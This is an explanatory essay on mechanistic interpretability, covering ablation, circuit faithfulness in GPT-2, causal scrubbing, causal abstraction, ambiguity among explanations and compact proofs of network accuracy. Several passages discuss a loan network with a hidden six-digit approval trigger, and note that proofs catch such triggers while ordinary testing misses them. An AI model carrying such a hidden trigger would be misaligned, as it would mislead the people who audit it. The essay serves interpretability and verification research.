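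Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, start with short conditions and then try to prove that they guarantee the output. They train a decision tree to predict a network's output from the activity of neurons in a late layer, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. One rule for the digit 2 covered 917 training images without an error. On new images it was right 95% of the time and covered 18% of the cases it was meant to predict. A rule for the digit 5 made no errors on new images and covered 78% of its cases. A solver then tries to prove the rule for a box of values that encloses the supporting examples. If it fails, they shrink the box, down to a single example if necessary. The procedure therefore always ends with a proof, but in the worst case the proof covers only one image.

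Local guarantees may also be too numerous to combine into a short rule. In the network with 21 tests, an applicant who passes exactly 11 has only those 11 results as a sufficient reason. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 tests from 21, and a list of reasons covering every approval would need an entry for each. The rule "Approve if at least 11 tests are passed" is equivalent to that whole list. Whether the reasons can be combined into a short rule therefore depends on whether the language used to state it has a phrase like "at least 11 of".

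For numerical outputs, Wurm proves that no finite list of rules of the kinds above can determine the exact output for every input, unless the network's output is constant. Such rules can restrict the score to between 0.6 and 0.7 when income is in some range, but they cannot make it equal to some multiple of income. Wherever the score rises or falls, one could alter the network slightly without breaking any of the rules. The theorem does not apply to yes-or-no decisions, which can be fully determined by two rules such as "approve if income exceeds debts" and "refuse otherwise".

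### Which inputs have to count

A guarantee over all possible inputs covers cases that random testing would miss. The loan network described earlier approves any application whose reference number ends in six particular digits. "Debts exceed income" is therefore not a sufficient reason for a refusal, because changing the reference number could reverse the decision. Every sufficient reason must include at least one digit of the reference number, a detail that would help an auditor but confuse the applicant.

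Most possible image inputs are of no interest. If the solver can give the free pixels any values, it will search through images that are mostly random noise, and may keep a pixel in the rule only because one of those images changes the network's output. *VeriX* calls it neither necessary nor realistic to allow every possible input. Most of the work above therefore lets each free feature move only a limited distance from its actual value. For text, *VeriX* describes a method that lets each word change only to one of its closest substitutes.

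The limit affects both the reason and the running time. Suppose a network approves an applicant if their income exceeds their debts, and one applicant has an income of 40,000 and debts of 25,000.

| Allowed change in each figure | Sufficient reasons for approval |
|---|---|
| 10% | none of the features needs fixing |
| 30% | income alone; debts alone |
| 50% | income alone |
| 100% | income and debts together |

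With changes of up to 10%, income is at least 36,000 and debts are at most 27,500, so the network always approves and the reason needs no conditions. With changes of up to 50%, debts can't exceed 37,500, so an income of 40,000 is enough. Each row is a correct guarantee about the same decision, but only the last mentions everything the network compares. A reason may therefore be short only because the limit on changes is narrow, which makes it hard to interpret without knowing the limit.

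One could also allow only the combinations of values that occur in practice, which seems closest to what a bank or a doctor wants. But a sufficient reason can then include a feature that the network ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the network uses. Suppose, as before, that the applicants who ticked some box on the form are exactly those whose income exceeds their debts. If the solver can vary the box and the income separately, the box makes no difference to the output, so no sufficient reason includes it. If the solver can consider only realistic applicants, a ticked box implies that income exceeds debts, which guarantees approval. "Approved because the box is ticked" is then a sufficient reason.

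## Must the rule match the computation inside the network?

Whether an explanation has to match the network's internal steps depends on what people want to use it for. An engineer who looked inside the loan network would see that it gives the ticked box no weight. Someone who only wants to know who will get a loan may not care, because the box and the income always agree on realistic applications.

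A bank that wants to forecast next year's approvals has little reason to ask how its network computes them. If next year's applicants resemble this year's, a rule that matches the network's outputs now will match them then. Among applicants with debts, the subtracting and dividing loan networks approve the same people, so knowing which one the bank owned would not change the forecasts.

The steps matter once the inputs or the network change. The subtracting network can handle an applicant with no debts, but the dividing network would have to divide by zero. If an engineer raises the final threshold by 0.1 to make the bank stricter, the subtracting network's decisions hardly change, and "approve if income exceeds debts" still describes them. The dividing network, however, now approves only people whose income is more than 10% above their debts, so the rule no longer describes it.

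### Three kinds of ablation

To find out which steps a network takes, researchers interfere with it while it runs. In an ablation, they replace a component's activation and see whether the output changes. The result depends on which replacement they use.

Suppose a neuron in the loan network always has a value between 90 and 110, and later layers rely on it being about 100. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value that never occurs, so the output may change drastically even if the neuron carries no information about the applicant. Mean ablation sets it to its average, which removes whatever varies between applicants and keeps whatever is constant. But an average can also be unrealistic. If a neuron is 0 for employed applicants and 1 for self-employed ones, its average might be 0.3, a value no applicant produces. Resample ablation uses the neuron's value from another applicant chosen at random,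 which is realistic but may not fit the rest of the application.

The choice between mean ablation and resampling can determine whether a component looks important. Some networks have a backup that takes over when the main component stops varying. Mean ablation triggers this backup, so the main component seems useless. Under resampling, the main component still sends information, but about the wrong applicant, so the network's output gets worse.

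### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used ablation to test an explanation of a whole behaviour. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. They proposed that the model finds all the names, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one left. They attributed these steps to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

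They measured performance, F, by the average difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two names. F was 3.56 for the whole model M, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". To run the circuit C alone, they replaced the outputs of the other attention heads with their averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names (mean ablation). They applied three criteria.

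- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, meaning that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, meaning that the two still perform alike after losing the same parts.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there should be some K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance noticeably.

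Completeness is meant to detect duplicate mechanisms that an explanation has missed. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. The explanation implies that the model will fail if that sub-circuit is removed, but the model can still do the task using the other.

The circuit in GPT-2 small fell short of the model by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance. Each of its parts changed performance by at least 1% of the model's original score in at least one minimality test. The completeness result depended on how Wang and colleagues chose which parts to remove. When they removed random subsets, or all the heads of one type, the circuit and the model still performed similarly. When they picked parts one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found subsets with a gap of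 up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, which copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. It differed from the whole model by only 0.1, which made it more faithful than the fuller circuit. But removing random subsets of it was enough to show that it was incomplete. When the usual name-copying heads were removed, the fuller circuit lost only 5% of its performance, because the backups took over.

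Knowing the mechanism helped Wang and colleagues predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. If the model discards names that occur twice, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the wrong name scored higher than the correct one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

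The explanation also covers only the attention heads. The model's other layers (MLPs) kept running throughout, and when Wang and colleagues disabled all but the first of these, the model could no longer do the task.

### What an 87% score depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections between heads, which is closer to how the circuit was specified, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every word instead of only at the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations of these choices gave scores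 below 0%.

The 87% is a ratio of two averages. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging them gives a substantially higher score. Scores for individual prompts varied greatly, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and they recommend reporting the worst case too.

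Some of these choices have no correct answer, because they change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resampling from another string preserves the information, because the third character is third in every string. The circuit can then leave the connection out. Similarly, a researcher who wants to explain how GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next should use zero ablation, while one who takes that for granted should use mean ablation.

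The size of a circuit also depends on the faithfulness score it has to reach. On the same task, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that a standard model needed 1,000 connections for 85% faithfulness, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. A version trained to resist adversarial inputs needed 1,000 for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. A researcher who tested only at 85% would have judged the two models equally simple.

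### Causal scrubbing

A circuit says which parts matter but not what they compute. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests both claims by resampling everything that the explanation implies is interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of the loan network works out whether income exceeds debts, that the decision depends only on the answer, and that the rest of the network is irrelevant. For each applicant, the researcher

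1. feeds that part a different applicant for whom the answer is the same,
2. feeds the rest of the network an applicant chosen at random, and
3. lets the network finish its computation and compares its average loss (its error on the task) with the usual one.

If the hypothesis is right, none of these replacements should affect the network's behaviour. To test a larger hypothesis, the researcher works backwards from the output and repeats the replacement at each step. Miller and colleagues note that doing this in full is often impractical, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially with its depth.

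The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original),

where L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

Causal scrubbing compares average losses instead of the full pattern of outputs because an explanation of the full pattern would have to say where any noise in the network's behaviour comes from. Even for an untrained network, which does nothing interesting, it would have to explain every output. When a theory predicts an activation imperfectly, the Causal Scrubbing paper suggests writing the activation as the prediction plus a residual error, and resampling the error from other inputs. If the loss stays the same, the theory has explained the performance. This works only if the error has no structure that the network exploits.

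In the loan example, suppose half the applicants would repay a loan and the rule would make the right decision for 900 of the 1,000. The network's decision differs from the rule's for 50 applicants, including the 30 new businesses. Scrubbing the residual moves these differences to applicants chosen at random, which leaves an average of 900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.05 = 860 correct decisions.

If the network's refusals of new businesses were all improvements on the rule, and 2 of its other 20 departures were too, the unscrubbed network makes 900 + 32 − 18 = 914 correct decisions. Scrubbing raises its error rate from 8.6% to 14%. Shuffling the correct answers would raise it to 50%, so the rule recovers (50 − 14) / (50 − 8.6) = 87% of the loss. If only 5 of the 50 departures were improvements, the network makes 900 + 5 − 45 = 860 correct decisions, the same as after scrubbing, and the rule recovers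 100%. The refusals of new businesses still follow a perfect pattern, which affects the owners of those businesses, but causal scrubbing doesn't detect it because it doesn't make the network more accurate.

### Swapping a value in a network that adds

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm more directly. The analyst changes an intermediate value in both and checks whether they respond alike. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from a run on another input, called the source. The input being processed is called the base.

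Suppose two networks add three digits, a, b and c. The first computes a + b in a hidden neuron and then adds c. The second computes b + c in a hidden neuron and then adds a. Both always give the right total. An analyst thinks the network they are studying computes a + b first.

The analyst takes (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source. On the source, a + b is 9. If the algorithm uses this value in place of the base's own a + b, it should output 9 + 3 = 12. The analyst then copies the hidden neuron's value from the source run into the base run. The first network does output 12. The second network's neuron stores b + c, which is 5 + 9 = 14 on the source, so the network outputs 1 + 14 = 15 and the hypothesis fails for that network.

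A single pair can be misleading. For example, both networks would output 12 with (4, 5, 6) as the source. Researchers therefore repeat the swap for many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Over all one million pairs of inputs, the first network scores 100% and the second 6.7%.

The algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of the network if this agreement is perfect for every intervention allowed. In symbols,

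τ(N after I) = A after ω(I),

where N is the network, A the algorithm, I an intervention on the network, and ω(I) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement doesn't say where in the network each variable is. A constructive abstraction adds this by dividing the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and one for the neurons that correspond to none.

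Real networks seldom agree exactly with a simple algorithm. An approximate causal abstraction allows the two sides to differ by up to some tolerance ε:

max over I of d(τ(N after I), A after ω(I)) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between the two results. The bound limits how wrong the algorithm can be about the effect of an intervention. It is therefore different from the share of the network that the algorithm explains, and also from the error in ordinary use. The second adding network has no error at all in ordinary use, but after a swap its output can be 18 away from the analyst's prediction.

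One can also average the distance over interventions instead of taking the largest. Suppose a third network stores a + b + 0.01ab instead of a + b, and then adds c. After a swap, this small defect puts the output off by at most 0.81 and by 0.20 on average, and the output is right 90% of the time once rounded to a whole number.

Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what each component does, with a tolerance of ε applied to each component separately. Describing a component as "a mathematical function" would be true, but nobody could reconstruct the component from that description.

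### Thousands of explanations for one small network

These tests can rule out wrong explanations, but several incompatible explanations may pass. Suppose a fourth network keeps a, b and c in separate neurons and adds all three in its last step. An analyst can treat the sum of the first two neurons as a single variable and replace it with its value on the source input, leaving the difference between the two neurons unchanged. The output then matches the prediction of "a + b first" for every pair of inputs. By the same method, "b + c first" and "a + c first" also score 100%.

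Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, took networks small enough to search exhaustively and counted the explanations that passed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two strategies.

In the first, they looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent labellings on average, or about 45,500 in total. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate values under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, in 159 different places altogether.

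As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. These counts are underestimates because the search skipped the larger circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it offers few ways to tell explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but going beyond four functions didn't reduce it significantly further. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has made a comparable count for a language model.

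Some of the rival labels differ only in situations that never arise. In one circuit, the first hidden neuron is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only if both inputs are 0, so the first can never be 0 while the second is 1. Both "the first or the second" and "a copy of the first" describe a later neuron that combines the two, because the descriptions differ only in that impossible case.

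### Maps that contain the algorithm

In the fourth adding network, a + b existed only in the analyst's way of reading the neurons. A more elaborate way of reading them can supply a whole algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study alignment maps, which convert a layer's activations into separate variables. The map must be reversible, so that after a swap the analyst can convert the variables back into activations and run the rest of the network. They prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, at least for interventions whose values come from real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

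- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly speaking, the second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute from them what the algorithm would do. The third means that the map can always produce activations that lead to the required output. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, the second almost always holds for untrained transformers.

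They then tested whether neural networks can learn such maps in practice. In language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, they tested an algorithm for the same task of choosing between two names. With non-linear maps, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small untrained network for comparing pairs of inputs, accuracy was over 80%. The accuracy of one algorithm never rose much above 50% with any map, which they attribute to the maps being too small.

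The maps had partly memorised their training data, so accuracy was low on test sentences with names absent from that data. Testing a map on new names is therefore an easy precaution. But the proof concerns maps that exist in principle, and a good result on one kind of new input doesn't rule out a map that performs the algorithm's computation itself.

### Can stricter criteria leave one explanation?

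Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but can't do much computation of their own. In the largest language model that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would hope. The restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although there are clear examples in small recurrent networks. An analyst who uses only linear maps would probably miss such a variable.

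Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A separate direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can combine the two into one variable. Swapping that variable between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb's number.

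They prove that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They also found such a map in Pythia-1b, a real language model, without adding any neurons.

A more worrying example involves a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. A slightly stretched linear map found a variable that passed the interchange test. For example, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that held this variable, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Something else might have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2, but the model probably doesn't rely on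 this variable to add. Analysts should therefore swap a variable's value to test whether it can control the output, and also remove the variable to test whether the network needs it.

Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes, as measured by description length. This would count against a map that is longer than the algorithm it is meant to find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity in the map a gain in accuracy justifies. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more neuron. Simplicity also can't distinguish "a + b first" from "b + c first", because the two are equally long.

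One could also require an explanation to hold under every combination of ablations, as Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion does when taken literally. This would exclude the circuit without backup heads and many of the 85 XOR circuits, because a circuit that omits a working duplicate fails this test when someone disables the part it includes. Even if one removes only whole heads, a circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers search for the most damaging ones. Completeness also depends on the kind of ablation, so the ambiguities that Miller and colleagues found apply here too.

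The last option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes this approach from the start, counting every map that preserves the causal relationships as a valid alignment.

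This is reasonable for the fourth adding network, where all three accounts are true because adding three numbers at once gives the same sum as adding any two of them first. It is also reasonable for the XOR circuits if we take each explanation to mean only that its circuit is enough to compute XOR. The explanations conflict only if we take each to mean that its circuit is the one the network uses.

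The two labels for the later XOR neuron, "the first or the second" and "a copy of the first", make different predictions only for a combination of earlier neuron values that no input produces. Someone who only runs the network can use either label, but an engineer who plans to edit the earlier neurons should set them to that combination by hand and check how the later neuron responds.

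## Can a proof show that an explanation is complete?

Ablations and swaps test an explanation on a sample of inputs, and the result can depend on what the analyst puts in place of the removed parts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a test that avoids both problems. They use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how high the bound is.

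For the loan network, the theorem might be that the network agrees with the rule about income and debts on at least 90% of applications. An analyst who knew nothing about how the network works inside could prove this only by running applications through it. Another analyst, who thinks that the network subtracts debts from income, could check the few weights that do the subtraction and then show that all the other weights together are too small to change more than 10% of decisions. This second proof takes much less computation, but it fails if the network does something else.

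### Length and tightness

The theorems have the form

E[s(x)] ≥ b,

where s(x) is a score for the network's output on input x, E is the average over the input distribution, and b is the bound. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the accuracy.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a bound on its accuracy. The other is a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A record of the program's run is usually much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. This number measures the computation needed to check the proof and doesn't include the time researchers spend studying the network to find it.

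A bound's tightness is b divided by the true accuracy, so a perfectly tight bound scores 1. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound, but the proof is extremely long. Claiming that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, but it is true of every network. An analyst who doesn't understand the network can also get a bound between these extremes by running the network on half the inputs and assuming that it fails on the rest. For a network that is always right, this proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation. An explanation has to give a tighter bound than this for the same amount of computation.

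Gross and colleagues compare such a proof to an ablation in which the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values would reduce its accuracy most. If the proven lower bound on accuracy is still high, whatever the explanation leaves out can't matter much to accuracy.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained from different random starting points. Each model takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so all of them can be tested. The average accuracy was 99.92%. Since the right answer is always the largest number, this is also the fidelity of the rule "output the largest number".

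The researchers found that the attention head gives each number in the sequence a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. The head then copies each number to the output in proportion to its weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers zeroed the part of attention that depends on position, average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%. The direct path from the last number in the sequence to the output also has little effect.

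The simplest way to shorten the brute-force proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the sequence 20, 50, 35, 7. The network has to pick 50, and a mixture of 20 and 35 can't pull the output away from 50 more than the worse of the two would alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and only one other value, such as 20, 50, 20, 7, it is also right on the original. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, using the worst case for their order. They call this proof cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

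To avoid checking every combination of three, the program must use more information about the network. The network's attention to a number depends mainly on that number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. The program can therefore group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the network copies whichever of them would do the most harm to its answer. It counts a sequence as a failure if another number is too close to the largest but not equal to it.

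Such a program must combine worst cases carefully. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. But a program that finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 and −10, for a total of −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. Moving the shared part into one of the terms before taking the minimum avoids most of this error. This doubled the average bound with about the same amount of computation.

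The table shows the average bounds for the main types of proof. There were 102 proofs: one by brute force, one cubic and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the trick for shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% |
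| Sub-cubic with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest limits on the errors | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is a large improvement on brute force. By these estimates, 34 million operations would run the network on only about four of the 16.8 million sequences. The last three proofs need fewer operations to check the attention or the direct path, but the total barely falls, because Gross and colleagues found no way to check the copying with far fewer operations. A network of this kind has about 8,300 weights, so even the shortest proofs use roughly 250 operations per weight.

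The reduction in computation is greater for longer sequences. The researchers trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Across all the strategies, proofs that relied more on an understanding of the network tended to have looser bounds, because they were also shorter and every simplification discards some detail. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. The simplified proofs treat attention as if it followed a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. In one type of proof, how closely a network's attention followed this pattern accounted for about 40% of the variation in tightness.

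### Small errors at their worst

The bounds get weaker mainly because of small errors that seem to have no structure. Suppose an explanation of the loan network leaves out 100 small terms, each of which raises or lowers an applicant's score by 0.01, and the score without them is 0.3 above the approval threshold. In the worst case, all the terms lower the score, by a total of 1, and the network refuses the loan. Without more information about the terms, a proof has to count this applicant as a case where the explanation fails.

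If a coin toss decided the sign of each term, most of the terms would cancel. The total would typically be about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, and it would wipe out the lead of 0.3 only about 0.2% of the time. The gap between the worst case and the typical total widens as the number of terms grows. With 10,000 terms, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is 1.

The same thing happens in the networks that find the largest number. A product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked random. In one network, this remainder changed the difference between any two attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the remainder has fairly little effect.

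Getting the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the four matrices, which takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. The leftover matrices can stretch a list of numbers by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. If the worst cases lined up, their product could stretch the list about 30 times, but it actually stretches it at most 7.6 times. A limit based on the separate factors allows an error of 43 in the difference between attention scores, which is more than the difference in scores between numbers six apart.

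Better methods reduced this limit to 5.67 but still required multiplying some of the matrices. The best limit the researchers obtained in time proportional to the number of weights was 97, and a cruder method gave 2,732. The choice of method greatly affected the average bound. When the researchers simplified only the attention, the bound was 67.5% with the kind of limit that took more computation and 31.6% with the kind that took the least.

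Noise is an obstacle because it has no pattern that could explain why the errors cancel, so a proof may have to check them case by case. Jason Gross, who led the project, gave another example in *40*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2025). Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for a particular collection generally requires comparing every pair, and 10,000 directions make about 50 million pairs.

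Gross said multiplying out the matrices would be feasible even in large networks if there were nothing between them. But most networks have non-linear steps between the matrices, and a proof has to allow for all the ways these steps could respond. This can take as much computation as running the network on every input.

One possible remedy is to retrain networks to suppress the errors, and Gross was advising projects that do this. Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in a matrix product and using statistics to bound the rest, which Gross thought promising. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, an approach the Alignment Research Center is developing.

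### Networks that combine permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. The networks have one hidden layer and combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. For each pair, the network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

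Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. In one explanation, each neuron gives the same value to every permutation within a block of related ones. Wu and colleagues found more structure. In their account, groups of neurons represent a permutation by how it rearranges a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. If a network did exactly this, the right answer would beat the runner-up by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so running the network on one pair would establish the margin for all 14,400.

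A real network only approximates this, so the program builds an idealised version from the explanation. It computes the right answer's lead in that version, then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and it established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. For about half of the networks, however, the bound was 0%. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that a different 45 departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the required neurons. The average bound was about 0% for these networks and 91.7% for the other 55. The failed proofs thus showed that the explanation did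 not cover all the networks.

The explanation based on blocks gave a bound of 0% for every network because it doesn't specify some of the weights, and the proof had to assume the worst about them. Earlier researchers had tested this explanation by intervening on the networks and had found nothing against it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the explanation can't describe and got qualitatively similar results, so the interventions were too weak a test in this case.

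But a bound of 0% doesn't refute the explanation based on blocks. Wu and colleagues say that the explanation includes real observations about the networks, and that some of their own worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a loose bound is much weaker evidence against one.

### Can someone game the score?

Gross told Filan that proofs would give an automated interpreter a target it can't cheat. OpenAI, for example, used one language model to label the neurons of another, but it is hard to know how far to trust the labels. If the interpreter had to produce a proof instead, researchers could grade its understanding by the proof's length and tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs to assess mechanistic explanations from any source, because they measure both accuracy and simplicity.

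The claim is correct in one important respect. A persuasive but wrong explanation can't raise the bound above the true accuracy, because the program has to give a valid bound even if the explanation is false. For example, Sutter, Minder and colleagues matched language models with random weights to an algorithm, but no proof could give those models a high bound because they can't do the task.

A proof also accounts for hidden triggers, because it divides the inputs into groups and assumes the worst case for each one. If a group contains the loan network's six-digit trigger, the proof must either handle that number separately or count the whole group as failures. The analyst can also reweight the groups to get a bound for a different mix of applicants, such as those in the freelancers' town. The new bound may be loose if the proof devoted little computation to the groups that are common in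 the new mix.

But the score also depends on the proof writer's skill. The trick for shared terms raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, even though the account of how the network finds the largest number stayed the same. There is also no agreed way to weigh a proof's length against the tightness of its bound. The cubic proof has a higher bound than the sub-cubic one but takes about 16 times as many operations, and the method doesn't determine which represents the better understanding.

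A good score doesn't guarantee that a person would understand the proof. The time it takes to find a proof doesn't count towards the score, so a computer could search for one that is short, tight and incomprehensible. A short proof can also leave out facts that people would want to know. In the networks that find the largest number, attention scores rise almost linearly with a number's size. Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs don't need this fact, so one couldn't expect an automated search for short proofs to discover it.

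### Does proof ask too much of large networks?

All these results come from small networks doing simple mathematical tasks. Gross and colleagues note that people have formally verified very few large pieces of software, none of them comparable to a large transformer. They call it an open question whether their approach can scale. They think proving things about networks is hard mostly because understanding them is hard.

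In March 2025, Gross described a four-week-old project that uses crosscoders to work towards proofs for language models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of all of a network's layers together. The proof would first compute how well the language model would predict text if the crosscoder were perfect, and then bound how much the crosscoder's errors could change the result. To avoid doing this separately for every piece of text, one has to show that the crosscoder's latents hardly affect each other. The plan was to check the latents in pairs.

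Gross thought the resulting bounds would almost certainly be useless unless there were nearly as many latents as pieces of text. The project therefore aimed to measure how much each interaction between latents would add to a proof's error, without completing the proof. Large interactions would show researchers where the crosscoder's explanation of the network is incomplete.

The networks that combine permutations support the view that failed proofs reflect poor understanding, because the explanation didn't fit most of the networks with a bound of 0%. The remainder in the attention matrices is a counterexample. Gross and colleagues knew it was fairly harmless, because they had multiplied out the matrices and found an error of at most 1.85, but they had no short argument for this. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up. If they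 are right, some explanations will have no short proof with a tight bound, even though they leave out only noise.

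## Can an explanation be complete without a proof?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees will never be workable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for too many incidental interactions between a network's parts. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead. In a heuristic explanation, the analyst assumes that the network has no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, makes a best guess on that basis, and revises the guess if more structure turns up.

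Mathematicians reason this way about π. They haven't proved that a tenth of its decimal digits are 0s, but they have found no pattern in the digits, so their best guess is 1/10.

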